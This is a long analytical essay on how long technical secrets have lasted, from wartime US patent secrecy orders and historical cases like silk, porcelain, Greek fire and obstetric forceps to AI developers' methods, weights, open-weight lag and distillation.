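The United States had more success with a shorter and narrower policy. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep secret anything in a patent application that might harm national defence if it became public. An inventor under such an order could not publish the invention, sell a product that would disclose it, or apply for a patent abroad without permission. From 1941 the penalties for disclosure included up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

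*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the US Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the height of the war, the orders covered more than half of new applications in some fields, such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government cancelled most of them on 30 November 1945, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

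Gross used this sudden release to test whether the orders had worked. New inventions often need new words, so he collected 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Nearly 100 of them came from secret applications. He then counted how often each word appeared in the text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Words from secret applications were no more common than the others before 1945, but their use jumped that year and stayed higher for at least ten years. If many of the inventions had leaked into print before then, the increase should have started earlier.

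This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions from the public, but it doesn't show what foreign governments knew. Soviet intelligence did not publish the American atomic documents it obtained, so the same test would have missed that theft. (Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his sample.) Wartime censorship and classification operated alongside the orders, so Gross can't isolate the effect of the orders.

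The American orders had several advantages over the British bans. Most lasted only a few years. They covered inventions that few people had seen, whereas British textile machines ran every day in front of thousands of workers. The war had also cut off much of the trade and travel through which knowledge spreads, and many inventors presumably wanted to help win it. The Patent Office knew whom to warn because the inventors had written to it.

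Secrecy also slowed later invention. Gross compared how often later patents cited secret patents and others filed in the same field and year. A secret patent filed in 1945 spent only a short time under a secrecy order, while one filed in 1940 might have spent five years. Among patents from firms without government research contracts, the secret ones filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later at least once. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. Inventors did eventually use the ideas, but they seem to have missed a generation of improvements because of the secrecy.

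Government contractors showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret work with one another. Small firms without contracts suffered most. Firms that had received many orders in a field were less likely to file patents in it after the war, and this lasted until at least 1960. Some may have stopped inventing, while others may have kept their inventions secret. Gross thinks the first explanation is more likely, because large firms could have switched to secrecy more easily, yet they changed their behaviour less.

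The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company DuPont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from the other patents.

A few secrecy orders lasted much longer than the war, and two wartime patent applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000. Others may still have made the same inventions independently, as happened with public-key cryptography. Congress made the system permanent in 1951. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that 5,792 orders were in force in 2018. Some companies avoid patents altogether. The rocket company SpaceX has said it does so because Chinese competitors would use its patents as a "recipe book".

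### Hired engineers and Chinese chips

Modern chip companies have much the same problem Britain had with Slater, because an engineer who has run a process can take it to a new employer. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016. That December, South Korean prosecutors announced charges against ten more people in connection with CXMT, including other former Samsung employees.

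According to the prosecutors, Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won, more than a billion dollars, over five years to develop the process. They alleged that one engineer copied hundreds of its steps by hand before leaving for CXMT. Security software that monitors downloads and emails can't detect handwritten copies. The prosecutors said that CXMT adapted the process to its own equipment and began mass production in 2023, about seven years after Samsung. The stolen information can't explain all of CXMT's progress, since the company had also acquired technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

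The machines that print the most advanced chips have been harder to copy. They use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. Recruiters had offered large signing bonuses, and some of the engineers worked under false names.

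The prototype could produce the light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers began selling chips made with the technology in 2019. If the Chinese team succeeds in 2030, it will have taken about five years from prototype to chips, compared with ASML's eighteen, and will still be eleven years behind. The optics were one of the team's main difficulties. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so engineers who had worked only at ASML would not have learned how to make them.

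## The secrets that lasted longest

Few of the secrets described so far lasted more than thirty years. According to popular histories, some others lasted for centuries, including Chinese silk, the weapon known as Greek fire and a family's method of delivering babies. People remember these cases because they lasted, so they don't show how long secrets usually last. But even one technical secret kept for centuries from capable rivals who badly wanted it would show that secrets can last that long.

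If rivals had a good substitute for a secret, or saw no profit in it, the secret lasted mostly because they had little reason to look for it.

### Silk and porcelain

The Chinese were making silk by about 2700 BC, and the Byzantine Empire obtained its first silkworms around AD 552. That gap of more than 3,200 years is probably the longest lifetime anyone has claimed for a technical secret. But for most of that time, hardly anyone around the Mediterranean had seen silk. Romans began buying it in quantity around the first century BC, which leaves about six centuries when the West had a strong motive to learn how to make it.

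In the first century AD the Roman writer Pliny thought the Chinese combed silk off leaves. About a hundred years later the Greek traveller Pausanias knew that it came from an insect that people kept and fed, though he got the insect's diet and life cycle wrong. The West therefore knew where silk came from about four centuries before it produced its own, but it lacked live silkworms, which no experiment could produce. According to the Byzantine historian Procopius, monks who had lived in the East offered to fetch eggs for the emperor Justinian, who wanted to stop buying silk through his Persian enemies.

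Popular accounts add that Chinese emperors executed anyone who exported silkworms. In the best-known smuggling story, a Chinese princess hid eggs in her headdress when she married the king of Khotan, in Central Asia. The pilgrim Xuanzang heard this in Khotan in the seventh century, long after the supposed wedding, so it is closer to legend than to record. Khotan, Korea and Japan did all have silkworms before Justinian, however. Distance and the need for live silkworms or eggs protected the secret. It can't have depended on everyone keeping quiet, because huge numbers of Chinese farming households knew how to raise silkworms.

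China was also making true porcelain, which is hard, white and translucent, by the ninth century at the latest. Korean potters learned to make it within a few centuries, and Japan began in the early 1600s with Korean help. Europeans had a strong motive to copy it only after Portuguese ships brought large cargoes in the sixteenth century. A Medici workshop in Florence made a softer imitation in the 1570s, and Dutch potters sold painted earthenware as a cheap substitute.

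Europeans finally invented porcelain independently. Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, was holding a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, in the hope that he could make gold. Böttger worked on porcelain with the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, and American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* attributes their success above all to careful experiments. The last step was to replace one of the clays with kaolin, which is white. The Meissen factory's own history dates the first successful firing to 15 January 1708, while *Meissen Chymistry* dates the first white porcelain to 1709.

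Meanwhile, a French Jesuit, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, was learning the method from converts who worked at Jingdezhen, the centre of Chinese porcelain making (American Ceramic Society, *Rivalry and Dresden plates and quilts, oh my*). The Saxons already had a factory by the time he wrote his first long report on it in 1712.

Saxony kept its own porcelain secret for about eleven years. Augustus moved the factory to a clifftop castle at Meissen in 1710 to protect the formula, according to the Frick Collection. In 1717 Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, used his diplomatic connections to recruit a painter, an expert kiln builder and the man who ran Meissen's kilns. By about 1719 his factory was making hard porcelain, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century*.

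Most accounts assume that the recruits brought the recipe with them. Sturm-Bednarczyk and O'Donovan (2005) disagree in *The Early Viennese Porcelain of Claudius Innocentius du Paquier*, because Vienna used a different chemical compound. If they are right, the recruits may have brought du Paquier mainly skill in building and firing kilns. The American Ceramic Society credits d'Entrecolles's conversations with the founding of the Vienna factory, but that is hard to reconcile with the museums' accounts of hired Saxon staff.

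### Italian glass and silk machines

Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291. The official reason was the risk of fire, but the move also made glassmakers easier to watch, and their guild forbade them to work abroad. Around 1450, Murano's glassmakers developed *cristallo*, the clearest glass in Europe. Emigrants were making similar glass in Antwerp by about 1550 and in London by the 1570s, and in 1612 the Florentine priest Antonio Neri printed a book of glass recipes. The secret of *cristallo* lasted about a century, among perhaps a few hundred people, before rivals hired glassmakers who knew it.

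Stories that Venice sent assassins after the emigrants are harder to confirm. In 1667 two Murano workers died in Paris, where the French government had hired them to make mirrors. People suspected poison, but nobody proved it.

Bologna's secret was a mill that used water power to twist silk filaments into strong thread. History of Information's *Lombe's Silk Throwing Mill* dates the first evidence of a powered twisting machine to the thirteenth century. According to the historian Carlo Poni, Italians kept using, improving and enlarging the circular machine for centuries. The Bolognese design reached Venetian territory in the 1500s. In Padua in 1607, Vittorio Zonca published engravings of such a mill, and the Bodleian Library in Oxford had a copy of his book by about 1620. Yet England had no successful mill of this kind for another century.

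Part of the reason may be that few people in England were trying. In 1702 Thomas Cotchett opened a silk mill in Derby with Dutch machines, but the mill couldn't make good thread, according to Revolutionary Players' *Thomas Lombe*. John Lombe, who had worked for Cotchett, then went to Piedmont, Italy, and got a job in a workshop that used the secret machines. The BBC's *Killed for spying* recounts that he sketched them at night and took the sketches to Derby in 1717. Lombe died suddenly at 29, and Spybusters' *Killed for Spying* (2019), which reprints the BBC's text, calls it local legend that the Italians sent a woman to murder him in revenge.

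Lombe's job probably taught him things that Zonca's engravings could not, such as that silk twists properly only in warm, damp air. The Italian sun provided the warmth, but the Derby mill had to be heated evenly. Chaloner's *Sir Thomas Lombe (1685-1739) and the British Silk Industry* quotes a writer who doubted, even after the Derby mill was running, whether all the men in the kingdom could build another. But the writer was asking for public money to build three or four more, and so had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

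### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships. *Greek Fire* (Cartwright) dates its first use to 678 and credits its invention to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria. *Secrecy, technology, and war* (Roland, 2017) follows its history to 1204, when crusaders captured Constantinople. Greek fire is the best candidate for a military technique that stayed secret for centuries, given this long history and the strong reasons the empire's enemies had to want it.

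The main ingredient of Greek fire was probably not much of a secret. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII wrote a manual telling his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for the weapon, and to explain that an angel had revealed it. Haldon (2006) points out in *'Greek fire' revisited* that the same manual lists places around the Black Sea and the Caucasus that supplied crude oil. Haldon also discusses a rival theory by Theodoros Korres, who thinks the Byzantines threw Greek fire from catapults in containers but agrees that it was mainly petroleum.

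The hard part of using Greek fire was probably spraying it. According to the chronicler Theophanes, the Bulgarians captured 36 of the bronze spraying tubes in 812, along with a supply of the liquid, but no record shows that they ever used them. They may have lacked trained crews, or the equipment for heating and pressurizing the oil.

There is too little evidence to be sure that the secret held for 500 years. Arab armies had their own petroleum weapons, which were at least a partial substitute. Arab writers also mention fire-throwing ships from the ninth century, which may have worked in the same way.

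The Byzantines eventually stopped using Greek fire too, possibly because they forgot how to propel the flame or lost control of the oil supply, according to Southern Cross University. Limiting a technique to very few people reduces the risk of a leak but makes the technique easier to lose. In 2002 Haldon led an attempt to recreate Greek fire using crude oil of the kind found between the Black Sea and the Caspian, but nobody can check the result against the original recipe.

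### The Chamberlen forceps

The best-documented technique to stay secret for a century was the Chamberlen family's use of forceps to deliver babies. The Chamberlens were surgeons and physicians who fled from France to England in 1569. At the time, midwives called a surgeon to an obstructed birth only when the baby was dead and the mother might still be saved. The Chamberlens invented forceps with two curved blades that fit around the baby's head, so they could deliver it alive. Jenkins (2019), a historian of obstetric instruments, thinks the inventor was probably one of two brothers, Pierre and Peter. Pierre outlived Peter and died in 1631, so the forceps were at least 102 years old when Edmund Chapman first described them in print in 1733.

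For decades, other practitioners didn't realise there was a secret. In 1634 the College of Physicians told the House of Lords that its members used iron instruments as skilfully as the younger Peter Chamberlen's son did. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen, the next in line, tried to sell the method to the French Crown. François Mauriceau, the leading man-midwife in Paris, tested him with a patient whose pelvis Mauriceau thought too narrow for delivery. Hugh failed, the woman died, and he returned home without selling the method.

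In 1673 Hugh Chamberlen published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook. He wrote in the introduction that he, his father and his brothers could deliver babies in difficult births without hooks, but that publishing their method would harm their income. Every reader now knew that a solution might exist, but the announcement set off no rush to find it, unlike the news of Hiroshima, which helped persuade Stalin to build a bomb. Hugh was advertising his own services and had failed in public, so other surgeons had good reason to doubt him. The closest anyone came to reinventing the instrument was around 1720, when Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed a pair of "iron hands" in Paris. Palfyn may have heard something about the Chamberlens' design.

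By then the family was selling the forceps to selected practitioners, apparently making sure that their territories did not overlap. The buyers had paid for an advantage, so they had as much reason to keep quiet as the sellers. The instrument was also hard to use without teaching. In 1702 one buyer, James Douglas, struggled for an hour until a blade bent straight, and had to leave the woman undelivered. The buyers kept the secret until 1732, when the last Chamberlen practising midwifery died. Chapman's book, published the next year, described the forceps as well known to all the principal men of the profession.

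Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* also puts the life of the secret at more than a hundred years. But it was kept that long only from the public and from practitioners who had not bought it. Outsiders had the instrument by 1702, about seventy years after Pierre's death.

Some famous details about the Chamberlens are doubtful. Case Western Reserve University's *Mystery Instruments* repeats a rumour that they carried the forceps in an enormous gold-covered box, and says they blindfolded their patients. Beach Combing (2017), in *The Male Midwives Called Peter and the Empty Box Trick*, looked for the source of the tale and found no reference from before 1950.

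The Science Museum Group also reports a belief that Hugh sold the secret to the Dutch obstetrician Hendrik van Roonhuysen in 1692. Jenkins finds no proof of this, and the Roonhuysens' instrument, a simple metal lever, looked quite different. The lever was also kept secret, and according to a review of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus* (1782), it had enriched its inventor and those who shared the secret for nearly a century.

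### Coca-Cola

Coca-Cola's recipe dates from 1886. The company never patented it, because a patent would have made it public. Food Manufacture's *YouTuber claims to have ‘discovered’ Coca-Cola’s secret formula after painstaking research* (2026) describes a steel vault in the company's Atlanta museum that reportedly holds a handwritten copy. Ingredients travel in unlabelled containers from several facilities, and staff at each facility know only the essentials of what they are making.

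In January 2026 Zach Armstrong, who makes science videos under the name LabCoatz, published a recipe that he says is nearly identical to Coke's. *If a YouTuber can reverse-engineer Coke, is your trade secret safe?* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he and two friends used mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals by the masses of their fragments. For a year their copies lacked Coke's dry taste, because their method detects only compounds that evaporate. The missing ingredients turned out to be tannins, which don't evaporate, so he added wine tannins. He took his target amounts from measurements that chemists had published in 2014.

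Armstrong's tasters were impressed, but only the company could confirm how close he came. According to The Analytical Scientist, he tested the real drink, tested a copy and then adjusted the copy. Any competitor with a laboratory could have done the same.

Competitors had little reason to copy Coca-Cola's recipe. Buntz thinks the company is safe because of its brand, its distribution network and the rules on importing coca leaf. Scientific American's *I'd Like to Make the World a Coke* explains that a New Jersey company removes the cocaine from the leaf Coca-Cola uses, and that ordinary buyers in the United States can't legally get coca leaf. When an employee and two accomplices offered Coca-Cola's confidential documents to Pepsi in 2006, Pepsi told Coca-Cola. Pepsi already had a successful cola and would have gained little by selling the same drink under another name. The recipe has also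 changed since 1886, so the company hasn't kept one unchanged formula secret for 140 years.

### Codebreaking and Crypto AG

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German messages encrypted with Enigma machines. About 9,000 people worked there at the peak. Most of the public learned of the work only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, Frederick Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. The staff kept the secret well, but its survival was not extraordinarily unlikely. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret with that many holders has about a one in three chance of lasting the 29 years from the end of the war.

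Moscow had known about the codebreaking at Bletchley Park since the war. John Cairncross, the spy who had probably passed on the British uranium report, worked there in 1942 and 1943 and gave the Soviets decoded messages.

The secrecy around Colossus lasted decades longer than its technical lead. Bletchley used Colossus, an electronic computing machine, from early 1944 to attack another German cipher. About two years later, in February 1946, American engineers who knew nothing of Colossus unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer that could do a wider range of calculations. The British government did not acknowledge Colossus until the 1970s.

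Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, the West German intelligence service, secretly bought it in June 1970, and the CIA owned it alone from June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* explains that American codebreakers designed weak versions of the machines, which produced characters that looked random but repeated often enough to break. Friendly governments got secure versions. At times in the 1980s, the machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

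Journalists proved the ownership in February 2020, nearly fifty years after the purchase. Only one member of the company's board had known in the early years, and *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring) notes that the owners hid the arrangement from employees. But by the late 1960s, several European intelligence services had learned of or guessed the company's earlier dealings with the Americans. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company (SecurityWeek). The inquiry's report (Swiss Parliament, 2020) also criticised the service for playing down the case's importance when it reviewed the matter in 2019.

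Suspicions also kept reaching the public. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know that his machines were rigged, and the publicity was disastrous for the company. In 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* printed a long account of the rigging. Many customers stayed, perhaps because they had no codebreakers skilled enough to test the machines and no obviously safer supplier. The Soviet Union and China, the two rivals that mattered most, had both the expertise and machines of their own. They never bought from Crypto, so the secret had failed against them from the start.

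### Classified for eighty years

A secret can stay classified for decades after rivals learn it. More than eighty years later, the US government still classifies many details of the bombs it dropped in 1945, but the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the plutonium bomb in 1949.

Outsiders have also worked out much of what remains classified. John Coster-Mullen, an American truck driver, spent years measuring bomb casings in museums and studying old photographs, then published a detailed reconstruction of the first atomic bombs. The government did not have to say which parts were right. It may reasonably keep such details classified to avoid helping a new nuclear state, even though its main adversaries have had bombs for generations.

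Some weapon data may be known only to the country that produced it. A possible example is the composition of Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States had to relearn how to make. But other nuclear powers have their own working warheads, so they don't need to make Fogbank, and a rival that learned its composition would have no reason to announce it.

### What the long-lived secrets had in common

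The table separates techniques from operational facts, which are facts about who did what, such as who owned a company.

| Secret | Kind | Lifetime | Holders | Rivals' motive | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk | Technique | About 3,200 years in the West | Probably millions | Strong from Roman times | Smuggled eggs |
| Chinese porcelain | Technique | At least 850 years in Europe | Thousands | Strong from the 1500s | Independent invention |
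| Meissen porcelain | Technique | About 11 years | A handful | Strong | Hired staff |
| Venetian *cristallo* | Technique | About 100 years | Hundreds | Strong | Emigration |
| Bolognese silk mill | Technique | At least 400 years in England | Probably hundreds | Strong in England from about 1700 | Espionage |
| Greek fire | Technique | Up to 500 years | Few | Strong | Lost |
| Forceps | Technique | About 70 years to first sales, 100 to print | Four in 1673 | Strong, but many doubted it | Sale, then print |
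| Coca-Cola recipe | Technique | 140 years, with changes | Few | Weak | Close copy in 2026 |
| Reading Enigma | Operational fact | 29 years after the war; Soviets knew during it | About 9,000 | Strong in wartime | Memoir |
| Ownership of Crypto AG | Operational fact | Nearly 50 years to proof | Few at the company | Strong | Leaked histories |
| First plutonium bomb | Technique | 3 months after the test; still partly classified | Thousands | Strong | Espionage |

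The oldest secrets lasted because rivals needed more than information to copy the techniques. Europeans also needed silkworms, the right clay or years of practice with a machine, and for long periods few of them tried to get these. Greek fire is the only technique here that may have stayed secret for centuries while capable neighbours badly wanted it.

Silk and porcelain also stayed secret partly because people could learn little about how to make them from the finished goods. The Chamberlens could hide even their forceps, because women gave birth under a sheet. The family and the people who bought the secret made their living from it, so silence paid better than fame until the last practising Chamberlen died.

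The operational facts lasted because nobody could discover them by experiment. They are subjective secrets in Quist's sense, like an invasion date. A foreign mathematician could find the flaw in a Crypto machine, but proving that the CIA owned the company required documents or a witness. Until such evidence appeared, the owners could deny each new story.

Some of the old protections for techniques are now much weaker. Chemists can identify clays and flavourings that earlier rivals had to guess at, and far more people have the training to try. Armstrong took about a year, using borrowed instruments, to imitate a recipe that Coca-Cola had guarded since the nineteenth century.

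## How long AI developers' secrets have lasted

AI developers' secrets include methods, such as a way of training a model to reason, and weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Weights are stored in a file, so a thief who copies them can run the model immediately, without the skill needed to make it. Nobody can rediscover another company's exact weights, but a rival can train a different model that does the same things. Know-how about large training runs is probably the hardest secret to copy, because much of it concerns what goes wrong when tens of thousands of chips work on one model for months.

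### From first use to public copy

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI disclosed that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from training on it.

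The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of similar ability, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The R1 paper showed that developers could train such a model simply by giving it problems whose answers a computer can check and rewarding correct answers. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm it later used for R1, so R1 was at least partly independent invention.

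OpenAI had probably been using its method privately for some time. In November 2023 Reuters reported that a project called Q* had excited some of the company's staff, and the news agency later linked Q* to OpenAI's work on reasoning. If Q* was the beginning of o1, the secret lasted at least 14 months, but only four of those came after outsiders could see that the method worked. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's success persuades others to put effort into the same problem. Hiroshima had a similar effect on Stalin. The essay also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information.

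In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had earned gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached the same standard on the same problems, along with a paper on how it had trained the model to check its own proofs. DeepSeek had matched the result in about four months, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found the same method as OpenAI, which had not explained its own.

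Anthropic withheld more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much stronger than its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as crediting human research for the gains it could identify and calling the details "research-sensitive". Outside reviewers learned more than the public, which could only guess whether the cause was a new method or a bigger training run.

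OpenAI may have made a similar advance at about the same time. In November 2026 it published the loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is weak evidence of a shared discovery, because the test text came from OpenAI's own code and the company may just have become better at training on code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's loss curve and noted that companies rarely share such data. OpenAI's oldest figure, for GPT-3.5, had stayed private for about four years.

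| Advance | First shown | Open counterpart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 | Mid-2021 | 7 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Olympiad gold medal | July 2025 | November 2025 | 4 months |
| Advance behind Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unknown, as the method is undisclosed | Unknown |

If rivals typically match an advance four months after it becomes public, the hazard rate is about 3 a year, three times the rate Mansfield's survey implied for industrial processes. At that rate, an advance has about a 5% chance of going unmatched for a year. But the list omits methods that companies have used without announcing them. Those may last much longer, because rivals don't know there is anything to look for.

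### How far open-weight models trail

In early December 2026, after news that American companies had used AI to find weaknesses in encryption, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models were behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a major open-weight model's score on the same index to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched, when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

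A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when somebody releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over every day in a period. It found an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

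The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. DeepSeek's technical paper put its V4 model 3 to 6 months behind the leaders, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put V4 eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

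Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at the upper end of the 4-to-7-month range.

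| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (2 when the weights came out) |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4, in Digital Watch | General | 8 months |

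Estimates of the lag can differ even for the same model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, which was 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* found that Llama 3.1 had only overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 that December.

All these figures are lead times between released products, and they don't show how long any particular secret lasted. They understate the leaders' advantage when a company keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They may also overstate how long methods stay secret, because a rival can know what to do but lack the chips to do it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A large training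 run might take three months, so a rival that needs a new run and still catches up in four months must have known most of what it needed within weeks of the leader's release, or have found another way to the same score.

A lag of the same length also matters more when progress is fast. The four-month lag Epoch AI reported for early 2026 was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Leaked weights and stolen files

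Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public message board. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked the weights of an older model. Both leaks came from outsiders the developer had trusted with a copy.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so its weights have apparently stayed secret for more than four years. But they had lost most of their value by December 2024, when anyone could download DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

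In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. From 2022 to 2023 he had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Large training runs require this know-how. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a note-taking program and converted it to PDFs, which helped him escape detection. The theft went on for about a year before Google noticed. The conviction doesn't establish that a Chinese company built anything from the files.

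In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at its competitor OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets.

Companies don't always disclose a loss promptly. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The company told its employees in April, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024. A survey of AI secrets in 2023 would have missed the breach, just as a survey of naval secrets in 1984 would have missed John Walker's spying.

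### Distillation

A rival can copy some of a model's ability without infiltrating the developer. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This resembles reverse engineering, because it starts from a product on sale. The rival never sees the weights or learns how the developer trained the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said it had counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) this way. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of a model's reasoning ability to another model.

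On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

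Both sides of the argument over distillation have something to gain from their version of it. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Brookings, 2026) notes that American companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation. Chinese developers want credit for their own research. The technical evidence favours the view that distillation is one factor among several. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' chips.

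Distillation also works less well as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics test. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Followers probably still need to do their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. A developer can stop rivals from distilling a new model by not selling access to it, but the developer then loses the income from those sales.

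### Job moves and published papers

California, where many leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Researchers move often and gossip. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a newsletter article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes companies recruiting key members of each other's teams who might know the "secret sauce". According to the article, knowledge circulates among these companies slowly and at high cost, and more freely among Chinese developers, who publish more.

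Meta's models had fallen behind by mid-2025, when it began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals on enormous pay. Less than a year later, in April 2026, it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, about the level that OpenAI and Anthropic models had reached two months earlier. Hiring can't explain all of this progress, because Meta also had a huge supply of chips and already employed many capable people.

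Methods spread more easily through published papers. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017. DeepSeek's papers helped smaller companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic could read them too, which is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders. Companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still used far more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they had learned everything from gossip and papers, they wouldn't have needed so many experiments.

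### What can't become secret again

Developers can withdraw a closed model by switching it off. AISI points out that they permanently lose this option once they release the weights, because anyone may have a copy, and that users can then remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as capable as the best model on public sale in early September 2026, is now permanently available to anyone with enough hardware.

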